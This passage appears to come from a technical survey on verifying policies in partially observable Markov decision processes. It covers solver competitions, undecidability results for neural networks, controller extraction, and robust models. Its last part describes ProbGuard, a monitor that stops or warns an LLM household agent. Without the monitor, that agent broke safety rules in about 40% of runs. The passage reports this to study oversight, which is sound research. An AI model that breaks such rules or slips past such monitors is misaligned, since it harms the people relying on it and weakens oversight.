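The winner of the main bit-level track solved 274 of 330 problems, proving 175 safe and finding failures in 99. On models that also contain arrays, the best tool solved 165 of 310. Of the 594 bit-level problems, 86 were not solved by any tool, and neither were 171 of the 640 word-level ones. Since the selection left out the easiest problems, these figures understate the tools' success rate on the full pool. Even so, a substantial share of problems remains unsolved, although the underlying problem is decidable and has mature tools and thousands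 of benchmarks.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A SAT solver can always finish in principle, because n variables have only 2ⁿ assignments. Property-directed reachability also finishes on every circuit, because a circuit has finitely many states. Exploring the beliefs of a POMDP, however, may never end. With a one-hour limit, a search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments and an endless search both time out. But every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution proof, and every safe circuit has an inductive invariant, which better heuristics could in principle find. For POMDPs, any fixed set of sound proof rules leaves some correct upper bounds without a proof.

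SAT and hardware tools also produce evidence for their answers that a separate program can check. Fichte and colleagues recall that in the first SAT competitions, nobody could verify a claim that a formula was unsatisfiable, meaning that it had no solution. If two solvers disagreed, the organisers checked the assignment from the solver that claimed to have found one. The rules of the SAT Competition (2025) require a logged proof for every claim of unsatisfiability and count the instance as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time.

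In hardware model checking, checking the evidence takes little time compared with finding it. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that tools could produce compact certificates and that the winner outperformed the earlier state of the art, which produced none. In the 2025 bit-level tracks, solving took 900 hours and checking 33. The checks found 9 faulty certificates among 992 claims of safety or liveness, and 23 faulty counterexamples among 833.

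POMDP tools could supply similar evidence. A finite-state controller proves a lower bound, which anyone can check by solving the controller's linear equations. A table of belief values can prove an upper bound by playing the role of an inductive invariant. For the intruder with a sensor, the table would list the values of the five grid points that gave the upper bound of 0.675. Anyone can check with a few multiplications that no action at these beliefs yields more than the listed value, which proves the bound regardless of how the tool found the numbers. However, some true upper bounds have no finite table of this kind.

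A POMDP's value is a number, so even loose bounds on it settle many threshold questions, whereas a SAT solver that times out has usually settled nothing. But learning from a failure is harder than in SAT, where one violated clause is enough to reject an assignment. A policy can miss its threshold because of many small risks. If it may fail with probability at most 0.3 and every failing path has probability 0.001, proving the policy inadequate takes more than 300 paths. Those paths may involve nearly all of its decisions, in which case the failure rules out few other policies.

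The evidence from practice is also much weaker for POMDPs. Hardware researchers can draw on thousands of circuits, while the POMDP category of the 2023 competition had only three models, chosen to suit the three tools. Even if the tools solved all three, that would not support the kind of claim that SAT researchers make.

The analogy works best for decidable POMDP questions. If the requirement has a deadline no longer than the number of states, the threshold question is PSPACE-complete, like hardware verification. If the controller has a fixed number of memory states and makes no random choices, the problem is NP-complete, like SAT. For these questions, experience with SAT and hardware is a good reason to keep looking for practical methods despite the worst-case results.

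### Termination provers

Tools that try to prove that programs terminate are a closer comparison for unrestricted POMDPs. Termination is undecidable, and when the question is whether a program terminates on every input, no general method can confirm all the "yes" answers or all the "no" answers. In this respect the problem is harder than the POMDP threshold question, for which a search eventually finds a policy that exceeds the threshold if one exists.

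To prove that a program terminates, a prover typically looks for a ranking function, a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. If a loop subtracts 1 from a whole number x as long as x is positive, x is a ranking function. To prove that a program can run forever, a prover often looks for a repeating pattern of steps. Some programs run forever without such a pattern, much as the beliefs of a robot that can't tell whether it has moved may never repeat.

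| Question | Worst case | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the formula have a solution? | NP-complete | An assignment | A resolution proof, possibly exponentially long |
| Can the circuit reach a bad state? | PSPACE-complete | A run, possibly exponentially long | An inductive invariant, possibly exponentially large |
| Does the program stop on every input? | Undecidable | A ranking function, if the prover can find and express one | A repeating pattern, if there is one |
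| Does the POMDP's reachability value exceed λ? | Undecidable | A finite-state controller, with no computable limit on its size | A finite table of belief values, if there is one |

Termination Portal's *Termination Competition* traces the contest between termination provers to a 2003 demonstration. Participants wrote problems on a blackboard, typed them into their laptops and shouted "solved" when their program succeeded. The competition now covers C programs, logic programs and many kinds of rewriting systems, which transform strings or expressions by fixed rules.

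Progress was uneven in the July 2026 results, which Frohn (2026) presented in *termCOMP ’26*. In the standard category for string rewriting, the prover MnM found 131 new proofs, all for problems that one contributor had submitted the year before. Several categories for rewriting expressions saw no progress. In the category for programs that manipulate integers, the prover Golem solved 459 more problems than before, but all the tools together produced only five new proofs, so other tools had already solved most of the problems Golem added.

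Problems designed to avoid the usual methods remained hard. One researcher contributed 14 expression-rewriting systems that were meant to run forever without a repeating pattern. Provers found a repeating pattern in three and solved none of the other eleven. Frohn also mentions a faulty termination proof and a contradiction between two provers that nobody could resolve. Developers of termination provers therefore also need answers that others can check.

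Termination provers are useful despite undecidability, probably because programmers usually have a reason to expect the loops they write to stop. The prover only has to find that reason or another one. Some POMDPs have a similar advantage. A protocol designer may know that an intruder learns nothing about a key and can only guess, which suggests a simple proof of an upper bound on the intruder's probability of success. But someone who models a robot with noisy movements on a large grid may not know whether its success probability is below 0.9, let alone why.

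Programmers can also rewrite a loop that the prover can't handle, for instance by limiting the number of repetitions. A POMDP modeller can similarly add a deadline, but only if the real system has one. For example, an intruder may continue past the thousand steps that an analysis covers.

Termination research has also begun to cover probabilistic systems. AProVE, a prover from RWTH Aachen, can always prove or disprove almost-sure termination for certain subclasses of probabilistic rewriting systems, according to a 2026 announcement by its developers. As with POMDPs, restricting the structure of the system makes an otherwise undecidable question decidable.

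### SAT solvers inside POMDP tools

SAT solvers also work on POMDPs directly. Whether a policy with fixed memory reaches its target almost surely depends only on which transitions are possible, so a formula can express the question without probabilities. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Martin Chmelík and Jessica Davies used this in 2016 to search for small policies. For a memoryless policy, one set of variables encodes which actions the policy may take on each observation, and another encodes which states it may visit. A third set encodes whether the target can be reached from a given state in at most k possible transitions. The clauses require every state the policy may visit to have a path to the target.

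This is enough for almost-sure success because the model is finite. From every state the policy visits, the chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps is at least some positive minimum, and the number of attempts is unlimited. Giving the policy more memory adds copies of the variables.

In 2021, Sebastian Junges, Nils Jansen and Sanjit Seshia used a SAT solver to find belief supports from which an agent can reach its target almost surely without entering a bad state. Once the solver has found a winning policy, later policies can lead to any belief support from which that policy wins instead of directly to the target. Joining several simple policies in this way can produce one that would be hard to find in a single search.

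Checking a quantitative threshold requires computing probabilities, which SAT solvers do not handle well. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, from November 2025, therefore splits the work between a satisfiability solver and Storm. The solver chooses the policy's actions one by one, and Storm checks whether the choices so far can still lead to a policy that meets the threshold. Storm does this by computing an upper bound, as PAYNT does for a family of controllers. If the bound is below the threshold, the choices so far are a conflict, and the solver learns a clause that excludes them.

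In the paper's example, a beetle crosses a grid whose tiles have four colours and must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Suppose the solver has chosen north on yellow, south on red and west on blue. Storm finds that the beetle can no longer be guaranteed to reach its target, and that it never gets to a red tile, so the choice for red did not contribute to the failure. The solver therefore rules out combining north on yellow with west on blue, which eliminates 16 of the 256 possible policies with one check. Dropping the choice for red serves the same purpose as leaving p and q out of the learned clause in the SAT example.

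The program, SMPMC, solved 262 of 372 benchmarks within 30 minutes each, including 75 that no other tested method solved. The benchmarks include POMDPs and families of Markov chains. The table compares SMPMC with PAYNT's best result for each task and with a simpler method that puts the whole problem, including the probabilities, into one large formula.

| Task | Benchmarks | SMPMC | PAYNT | One large formula |
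|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree that works in several environments | 112 | 77 | not supported | 24 |
| Small decision tree or limited cost, one environment | 72 | 54 | 54 | 31 |
| Solution that works in several environments | 82 | 43 | 43 | 7 |
| No extra requirements | 106 | 88 | 86 | 30 |

On the 260 benchmarks that PAYNT supports, SMPMC solved 185 and PAYNT 183. SMPMC's main advance is therefore the range of problems it can handle. In one of them, a robot has to collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are. An earlier search for a memoryless policy had failed, although its developers knew that one existed. SMPMC found a policy in the form of a five-node decision tree. The robot slips to the left of its direction of travel in 10% of moves, and the policy uses these slips to spiral across the grid until it has visited every cell.

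Like PAYNT, SMPMC searches only policies of a fixed size, so a failed search does not give an upper bound for all policies.

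## Checking a policy learned by a neural network

An engineer who has already chosen a policy needs only the probability that this policy fails, not a bound for all policies. Reinforcement learning produces such a policy by training a neural network. It tries out actions in a simulator and adjusts the network's weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine the policy.

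A guarantee for one policy can be much stronger than a guarantee for all policies. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) analyses a fully observed model of sepsis treatment with 717 states, based on about 17,000 patient records. The lowest survival probability under any policy in this model is 0.633, so a guarantee for all policies can be no higher. The highest is 0.8751, which a policy trained by Gross achieves.

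Fixing the policy also removes the source of undecidability in Condon and Lipton's proof, which is the question of whether a successful policy exists. For a given finite-state controller, a checker can compute the exact success probability and determine whether it meets the threshold.

### Following a trained policy through the model

COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built on top of Storm, checks policies learned by neural networks without memory. Starting from the initial state, it gives the network the observation for that state and adds to a Markov chain only the states to which the chosen action can lead. It repeats this for every new state and then passes the chain to Storm. COOL-MC treats the network as a black box, so a larger network makes each query slower but doesn't enlarge the chain.

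*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a model of three bridges whose owner has a limited repair budget over 20 years. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. Under a trained policy with four layers of 512 neurons, only 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions remain. The tool took 51 seconds to compute that a bridge fails with probability 0.0355 under this policy. The minimum over all policies is 0, so training missed a better policy. The deterioration rates are invented, so the result is not evidence about real bridges.

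The same method can reveal how a policy depends on its inputs. Gross changed the network's date input so that it always acted as if the plan were in its last four years. The failure probability rose to 0.075, which suggests that the policy neglects maintenance near the end of the plan, when later failures no longer affect its reward.

In the sepsis study, the trained policy reached the optimum partly because Gross first trained it to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm. During later training, a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. In 93.4% of the states, the most important input to the finished policy was the fluid dose of the previous four hours. Gross warns that such a policy may not work outside the model, even though the survival probability within the model is correct.

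A language model can also serve as the policy. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state in a prompt and convert the reply into an action. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same reply. The verification result applies to the combination of model, prompt and conversion program, so changing the prompt requires a new check. On small tasks such as crossing a slippery 4 × 4 grid, the open-source models they tested generally did worse than networks trained by reinforcement learning.

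COOL-MC requires a finite set of states and actions and a policy without memory. The memory restriction matters most under partial observation. Gross suggests storing the relevant history in the state, but if there are ten possible observations, storing the last four can multiply the number of states by 10,000. The bridge study avoids the issue by assuming that inspectors always rate a bridge correctly. Gross acknowledges that their ratings vary and that some corrosion remains hidden, but the data needed for a POMDP are rarely available.

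### Memory made of real numbers

A recurrent neural network's memory is a list of numbers h, which it updates to h′ at each step using the new observation z. The pair (s, h) of system state and memory determines the probability of everything that follows, as it does for a finite-state controller. But if the numbers in h can be arbitrary fractions, there may be infinitely many pairs.

One number is enough to store an entire history. Suppose the observations are 0 and 1, the memory starts at 0, and the update is

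h′ = (h + 2z + 1) / 4.

After observation 1, the memory is 0.75. If observation 0 follows, it becomes 0.4375. In base 4, these numbers are 0.3 and 0.13, where the digit 3 stands for observation 1 and the digit 1 for observation 0. Every history produces a different number, so the chain contains infinitely many pairs if the observations continue forever.

With exact arithmetic, a network can use such numbers to carry out any computation. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies networks that repeatedly process their own output. These networks have rational weights and at most four neurons per layer, and each neuron replaces negative values with 0 (an operation called ReLU). Bournez and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether any starting point in one given box ever leads into a second given box.

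The problem is decidable if there are at most T repetitions. It is NP-complete if T is written in unary and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Two numbers store the parts of the tape to the left and right of the reading position, again using only the digits 1 and 3 in base 4. The gap between these digits lets a continuous function read the first digit reliably. Most points in the starting box contain other digits and so do not represent a tape. The fourth number in the network's state rises above 0 as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and it never returns to 0, so that a run from such a point does not count as successful.

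Checking a single recurrent policy can therefore be undecidable, even in a model with two states. Suppose an agent can wait or press a button that leads to the target. The agent's memory simulates a Turing machine, and the agent presses the button when the machine halts. The policy succeeds with probability 1 if the machine halts and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that computed the success probability of every such policy to within 0.49 would solve the halting problem.

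In one respect, fixing the policy makes the problem harder. An algorithm can approximate the safety value of every POMDP, because some finite-state controller is always nearly as safe as the best policy. But if pressing the button counts as a failure, no algorithm can approximate the safety probability of every recurrent policy. An algorithm searching for the safety value can use a simpler controller, whereas a verifier has to analyse the policy that training produced. Unrolling the policy step by step will still reveal if its failure probability exceeds the permitted threshold, but it may never confirm that the policy is safe.

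A similar undecidability result holds for single-layer networks that make random choices. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) study ReLU networks that have rational weights and assign probabilities to strings. They prove that no algorithm can decide for every such network whether the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. If the network generates a string one symbol at a time, they add up to 1 exactly when the network stops with probability 1.

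### What limited precision changes

Real computers store each number with a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network has finite memory in practice. A network that stores D numbers with k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, 2025). Checking such a network's policy in a known finite model is therefore decidable.

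The number of memory states can still be enormous. A typical small recurrent network has 64 memory values of 32 bits each, which gives 2^2048 possible combinations, or about 10^616. A checker could build only the combinations that occur, as COOL-MC does with states, but the memory may differ after almost every history. With two possible observations at each step, there can be more than a billion histories after 30 steps.

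A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at every earlier observation, whereas a recurrent network compresses the past into a list of fixed length. A transformer that reads only the last L observations is a finite-state controller, though its number of memory states can grow exponentially with L. Without such a limit, the amount of information it uses keeps growing.

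Suppose the environment can produce any sequence of observations. A deterministic policy then has a positive probability of ever taking a forbidden action exactly when some sequence makes the network choose that action. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the corresponding question for transformers, which is whether the network accepts any input. It proves that this question is undecidable for a class of transformers with exact arithmetic, and remains undecidable if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

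With fixed precision, the question is decidable but still NEXP-hard. Limiting the input length also makes it decidable. A deadline sets such a limit for a policy, because a mission of 1,000 steps produces at most 1,000 observations.

Bergsträßer and colleagues analyse transformers with fixed precision in which each attention operation selects a single earlier or later position. Deciding whether such a network accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. The proof uses networks of size polynomial in n that count so far that the shortest input they accept has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 5, that is more than four billion symbols, and tests on shorter inputs would never find one that the network accepts.

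These results rule out a checker that is both correct and fast on every network with memory. They do not show how hard the check is for networks produced by ordinary training, and they give no reason to think that reinforcement learning tends to produce networks that simulate Turing machines or count to four billion.

### Replacing the network with a small controller

One way around this problem is to let the network find a good policy and then check a simpler copy of it. Steven Carr and colleagues introduced recurrent networks into POMDP synthesis in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Carr, Jansen and Topcu then extracted a finite-state controller in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) by adding a layer that rounds the network's memory to a few possible values.

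A model checker evaluates the controller. If the controller does not meet the requirement, the checker's diagnostic information helps to improve it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the approach as a cycle of training, extraction, evaluation and improvement.

Carr and colleagues report that their method outperformed traditional POMDP synthesis by three orders of magnitude and came within 2% of the best benchmark values. However, the number of memory states can grow exponentially with the number of rounded values. Ten values, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1, have 59,049 possible combinations.

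Lexpop, the program by Hudák and colleagues compared with SAYNT earlier, avoids this growth by choosing the number of memory states directly. It first uses Storm to read the POMDP and convert its transitions into tables, which a simulator uses to run 256 copies of the model in parallel. Although the program has access to the whole model, the training algorithm uses only simulated runs, so it doesn't have to explore beliefs.

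Lexpop then trains a recurrent network with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At first, the network may reach the target so rarely that it gets little useful feedback. For reachability problems, Hudák and colleagues therefore give a reward of 40 at the target and encourage the network to try varied actions. They also discount later rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, because training became unstable with a factor of 0.999. The final check, however, uses the original, undiscounted objective.

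After training, Lexpop records about a million steps of the network's behaviour and extracts a controller by one of two methods. The first, an automata-learning algorithm called Alergia, arranges the recorded histories in a tree. It merges two branches into one memory state if the actions that follow them show no statistically significant difference. If the network behaves like some finite-state controller, Alergia finds an equivalent one in the limit of unlimited data.

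The second method trains another network to copy the recorded actions. This network's memory consists of a small number of separate states, and at each step the network produces a probability for each possible next state. The usual training method needs to measure the effect of small changes, which it can't do if the network strictly chooses one state. During training, the memory is therefore a mixture of states that puts most of its weight on one and gradually approaches a strict choice.

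Lexpop then feeds every combination of memory state and observation into this second network. It records the probabilities of the next action and the next memory state, which define a randomised controller. Finally, Storm computes the controller's value in the POMDP.

Hudák and colleagues also tried to train the network with separate memory states directly by reinforcement learning. This would have made the extraction step unnecessary, but the network learned much more slowly.

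### How Lexpop compares with SAYNT

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT on seven models, two of which they had enlarged. SAYNT had 30 minutes per model. Lexpop took about 23 minutes for training and two to eight for extraction, on a processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. They ran Lexpop with ten random seeds and averaged the middle half of the results, but ran SAYNT only once because it is deterministic.

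The first four rows of the table show expected rewards, where negative numbers are costs, and the last three show success probabilities. Higher values are better in every row. The numbers in brackets are the average number of memory states in Alergia's controllers. All controllers from the second method had three memory states.

| Model | States | SAYNT | Recurrent network, simulated | Alergia's controller | Controller from second network |
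|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Smaller communication network | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| Larger communication network | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
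| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

Lexpop's controllers were better than SAYNT's on the five largest models. Hudák and colleagues explain that SAYNT has to explore too many beliefs on these models and relies mostly on its initial memoryless policy. On Evade, SAYNT's search therefore missed an improvement from 0.58 to about 0.85.

On Rocks-16, the cost of Lexpop's better controller is about 32% higher than that of SAYNT's. Most of this difference comes from training, since the recurrent network already had a cost of 48.17 before extraction. On the maze, the recurrent network did better than SAYNT in simulation, but the extracted controllers lost that advantage, and the remaining difference from SAYNT was not statistically significant.

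On the other models, extraction reduced the success probability only slightly, by at most 0.02 on Intercept and 0.01 on Evade, and by 0.03 on Drone. One reason may be that some observations reveal much of the state. Evade has 158,000 observations, or about one for every two states. But Drone has only 889 observations for 520,000 states, and three memory states still preserved most of the recurrent network's success.

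A controller with few memory states can still be hard to read. On Evade, three memory states and 158,000 observations give up to 474,000 combinations, each with its own action probabilities. The small memory mainly makes the controller easier to check, because the product Markov chain has at most three times as many states as the POMDP. Hudák and colleagues found that checking Alergia's larger controllers could take up to six times as long.

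Hudák and colleagues could not compare their method directly with the earlier extraction method because they could not get its program to run. They note that the earlier method trains the recurrent network on policies optimised for the fully observed MDP. Such policies gain nothing from gathering information. In the example of the intruder and the safe, a policy that can observe the safe goes straight to the correct room and never uses the sensor.

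### What Storm certifies

Storm's result is a proved value for the extracted controller in the given model. When the aim is to maximise success, it is also a lower bound on what the best policy can achieve. To rely on the guarantee, an engineer has to deploy the controller instead of the recurrent network.

The recurrent network and its copy may behave differently on histories that were rare in the recorded data. If they make different choices with probability 0.001 at each step, the probability that they differ at least once over 600 steps could be as high as 0.6. Their failure probabilities could then also differ by as much as 0.6.

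The values for the recurrent network in the table are estimates from simulation, usually with more than 2,000 runs per evaluation. If none of 2,000 runs fails, the true failure probability is below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. This may be enough to choose between policies, but it is not enough to show that a policy fails in at most one in a million runs. Storm's calculation includes rare events that did not occur in any simulated run.

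The certificate also does not show that the controller is optimal. These experiments show only that the best policy for Evade succeeds with a probability between about 0.85 and 1. Ho and colleagues' search does compute upper bounds, and Hudák and colleagues considered it, but its implementation could not handle their large reachability models.

### Checking the recurrent network directly

Other methods analyse the trained network without replacing it, but most check a single decision. For example, they can prove that a robot never chooses "forward" when its sensors report an obstacle directly ahead, even if the readings are slightly wrong. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider these the most mature tools in the field, but warn that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe over a long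 run, because small errors accumulate.

Even one decision by a recurrent network is hard to check, because it depends on the network's memory as well as the current observation. A common approach calculates a range for each memory value and considers every combination within those ranges. Many of these combinations can't result from any real history, so the checker may report dangers the agent will never meet.

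*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proposes a statistical alternative called RNN-ProVe. It runs the policy, collects the memory values that occur, and trains a classifier to recognise similar ones. For a given observation, it then samples memory values that the classifier accepts and counts how often the network chooses an undesired action. The user sets the permitted error and the confidence level, which determine the number of samples. Computing the exact share of memory values that lead to an undesired action is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a propositional formula.

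RNN-ProVe can handle recurrent networks and teams of agents for which the older tools are too imprecise or don't apply. But it measures the share of possible memory values that lead to a failure, whereas Storm computes the probability of failure. If 1% of the values lead to a collision, the robot may collide in almost every run or hardly ever, depending on how often its runs produce those values.

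## Agents whose environment is not fully modelled

Storm's certificate for an extracted controller, like every guarantee described so far, holds in one finite model with fixed probabilities. For example, the proof that the intruder with a sensor succeeds with probability at most 0.675 assumes that the sensor points to the correct room with probability 3/4. If the real sensor is correct with probability 0.85, this bound fails, even though the proof is valid for the model. An intruder who uses the real sensor once succeeds with probability 0.9 · 0.85 = 0.765, where 0.9 is the probability that the alarm stays silent.

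A language-model agent that edits code, reads email and browses the web has an environment whose states nobody can list. For agents in open environments like this, the lack of a complete model can be an obstacle before undecidability is, because the threshold question cannot be posed until someone writes down a POMDP.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. To find the success probability that a controller can guarantee, a checker solves the Bellman equation with a minimum inside the maximum:

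x(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σₛ′ p(s′) · x(s′),

where p ranges over all distributions that respect the intervals for state s and action a.

Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die in the fully observed Orchard game lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36. In the worst die for a given state, the three faces that are worst for the players have probability 7/36 and the other three have 5/36, since the six probabilities must sum to 1. The players win with probability 0.6314 with a fair die, 0.4315 with the worst dice and 0.7961 with the best. By comparison, not knowing what the thief had stolen lowered their probability of winning by only 0.6 percentage points.

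Part of this range comes from letting the bias change with the state of the game. Once the apple tree is empty, for example, the worst die favours apples. A real die with one fixed bias would probably give a narrower range. Storm can also handle parametric models, in which several transitions depend on the same unknown number, so the bias can be kept fixed throughout the game.

Getting even these intervals from data requires many samples. Estimating the probability of one face of a die to within 1/36 with 95% confidence takes about 700 rolls, and an interval a tenth as wide takes about 69,000.

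When transition probabilities are given as intervals, a designer who wants a controller that works should assume the worst probabilities for the controller, while a verifier who wants to rule out an intruder should assume the best probabilities for the intruder. The intervals cover only the transitions that the modeller has listed, so widening them doesn't add a missing transition, such as one for a die that rolls off the table.

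### Sets of possible POMDPs

A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. The agent doesn't know which one it is in, and the aim is to find a single controller whose lowest value across the set is as high as possible. Unlike in the multi-environment MDPs discussed earlier, the agent only partially observes the state.

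Hudák and colleagues extended Lexpop, their program that trains a recurrent network and extracts a finite-state controller from it, to sets of POMDPs. The extended version starts with one POMDP chosen at random from the set, trains the network on it and extracts a controller. PAYNT then finds the POMDP in the set on which this controller does worst. Lexpop adds that POMDP to its training set, resumes training and repeats the cycle until time runs out.

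The evaluation compared Lexpop with rfPG, an earlier method that also looks for the worst POMDP but adjusts the controller's probabilities directly, using gradients computed over the whole state space. Each method ran ten times on each model, with an hour per run. The table shows the worst-case value across the set of POMDPs, averaged over the middle half of the runs. Negative numbers are costs, the drone values are success probabilities, and higher is better in every row.

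| Model | States | POMDPs in the set | rfPG | Lexpop with Alergia | Lexpop with second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| Obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, enlarged | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
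| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

Lexpop did worse than rfPG on the two smallest models and better on the others. Its advantage was largest on the drone and moving-obstacle models, partly because Hudák and colleagues limited rfPG to controllers with a single memory state there. They did this because rfPG's gradients took so long to compute that it could not finish one round. The comparison shows that rfPG does not scale to these two models, but it does not show how well a larger rfPG controller would do with more time.

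Choosing the worst POMDP at each round was essential. When Hudák and colleagues instead picked the training POMDPs for the drone at random, training became unstable, and the extracted controller did far worse across the whole set than the network did on its training examples. A small random sample can easily miss the difficult cases. If 10 of 3,200 POMDPs were difficult, for example, 20 random picks would have about a 94% chance of missing all of them.

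Extraction was also harder than for a single POMDP, because the controller's memory must track both the hidden state and clues about which POMDP applies. On the enlarged Avoid model, the gap between the network and the controller grew as the network improved. A version of the second network with continuous memory matched the original, so the limit on memory caused the loss.

The final guarantee covers every POMDP in the set. A controller with a worst-case value of 0.59 succeeds with at least that probability in all 3,200 versions of the drone model. It may do worse in a version outside the set.

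### When the environment can respond to the agent

A robust POMDP lets the environment choose new transition probabilities at every step, from a set that may be infinite. In the version that Latha and colleagues study, the environment chooses after seeing the agent's action and may have only partial information about the state.

The agent's chance of winning can depend heavily on whether the unknown probabilities are fixed or can change at each step. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green at each step, and an agent can watch for as long as it likes before betting on the next colour. If the lamp is described by one of two POMDPs, with red having probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, the agent can work out which one it is in and win with probability as close to 0.9 as it likes. In a robust POMDP where the probability of red can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the environment can choose the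 probability after the agent bets, so the agent wins with probability only 0.1. This is too pessimistic for a lamp with a fixed defect, but it may be appropriate if an attacker controls the lamp.

Latha and colleagues prove that robust POMDPs are equivalent to two-player games with partial information if the environment chooses separately for each state and action and each set of distributions has finitely many corners. The set for the Orchard die has 20 corners, one for each choice of the three faces that have probability 7/36. The opponent in the game picks one of these 20 loaded dice before each roll, and can produce any die in between by picking at random.

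An ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP with only one possible set of probabilities, so the undecidability results for POMDPs also apply to robust POMDPs. Uncertain probabilities alone do not cause undecidability. If the agent and the environment both see the state, deciding whether the expected discounted reward exceeds a threshold is in both NP and co-NP. This means that "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, although nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem.

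### Learning a model from an agent's runs

All these methods still need someone to supply the states. This is feasible in a small, known environment, even when the agent is a language model. Gross and colleagues computed how likely five small open-source language models were to fall into the water on the slippery 4 × 4 grid. For four of them, the probability was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. Mistral 7B never fell in, but it reached only four states. Any route to the goal passes through at least seven cells, so it never reached the goal.

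For agents in less structured environments, researchers have started to estimate a model from recorded runs, but there is little of this work so far. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes only one study of probabilistic safety, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which applies a monitor of the same name to simulated household agents.

Suppose a household agent must never leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses three yes-or-no facts that matter for this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. These allow at most eight abstract states. ProbGuard converts each recorded run into a sequence of these states and counts the transitions. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a frequency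 of 16.85%. ProbGuard also adds 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that one missing from the recordings doesn't get probability 0.

The result is a Markov chain, on which PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each abstract state. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

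Wang and colleagues tested this on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They recorded 30 runs per task to learn each chain. The table shows how often the agent broke a safety rule and how often it completed its task.

| Response when the predicted safety falls below the threshold | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
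| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most violations, but about 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness and still cut violations by about two thirds.

ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned before all seven traffic violations and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations, and 0.01 seconds is too little time to do anything. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised a false alarm on every safe run.

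### What a learned model guarantees

A statistical theorem for ProbGuard shows that, after enough runs, the probability of staying safe in the learned chain is within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. This requires between 530 and 100,000 runs, depending on the household task. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs, and say that they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful rather than certify it.

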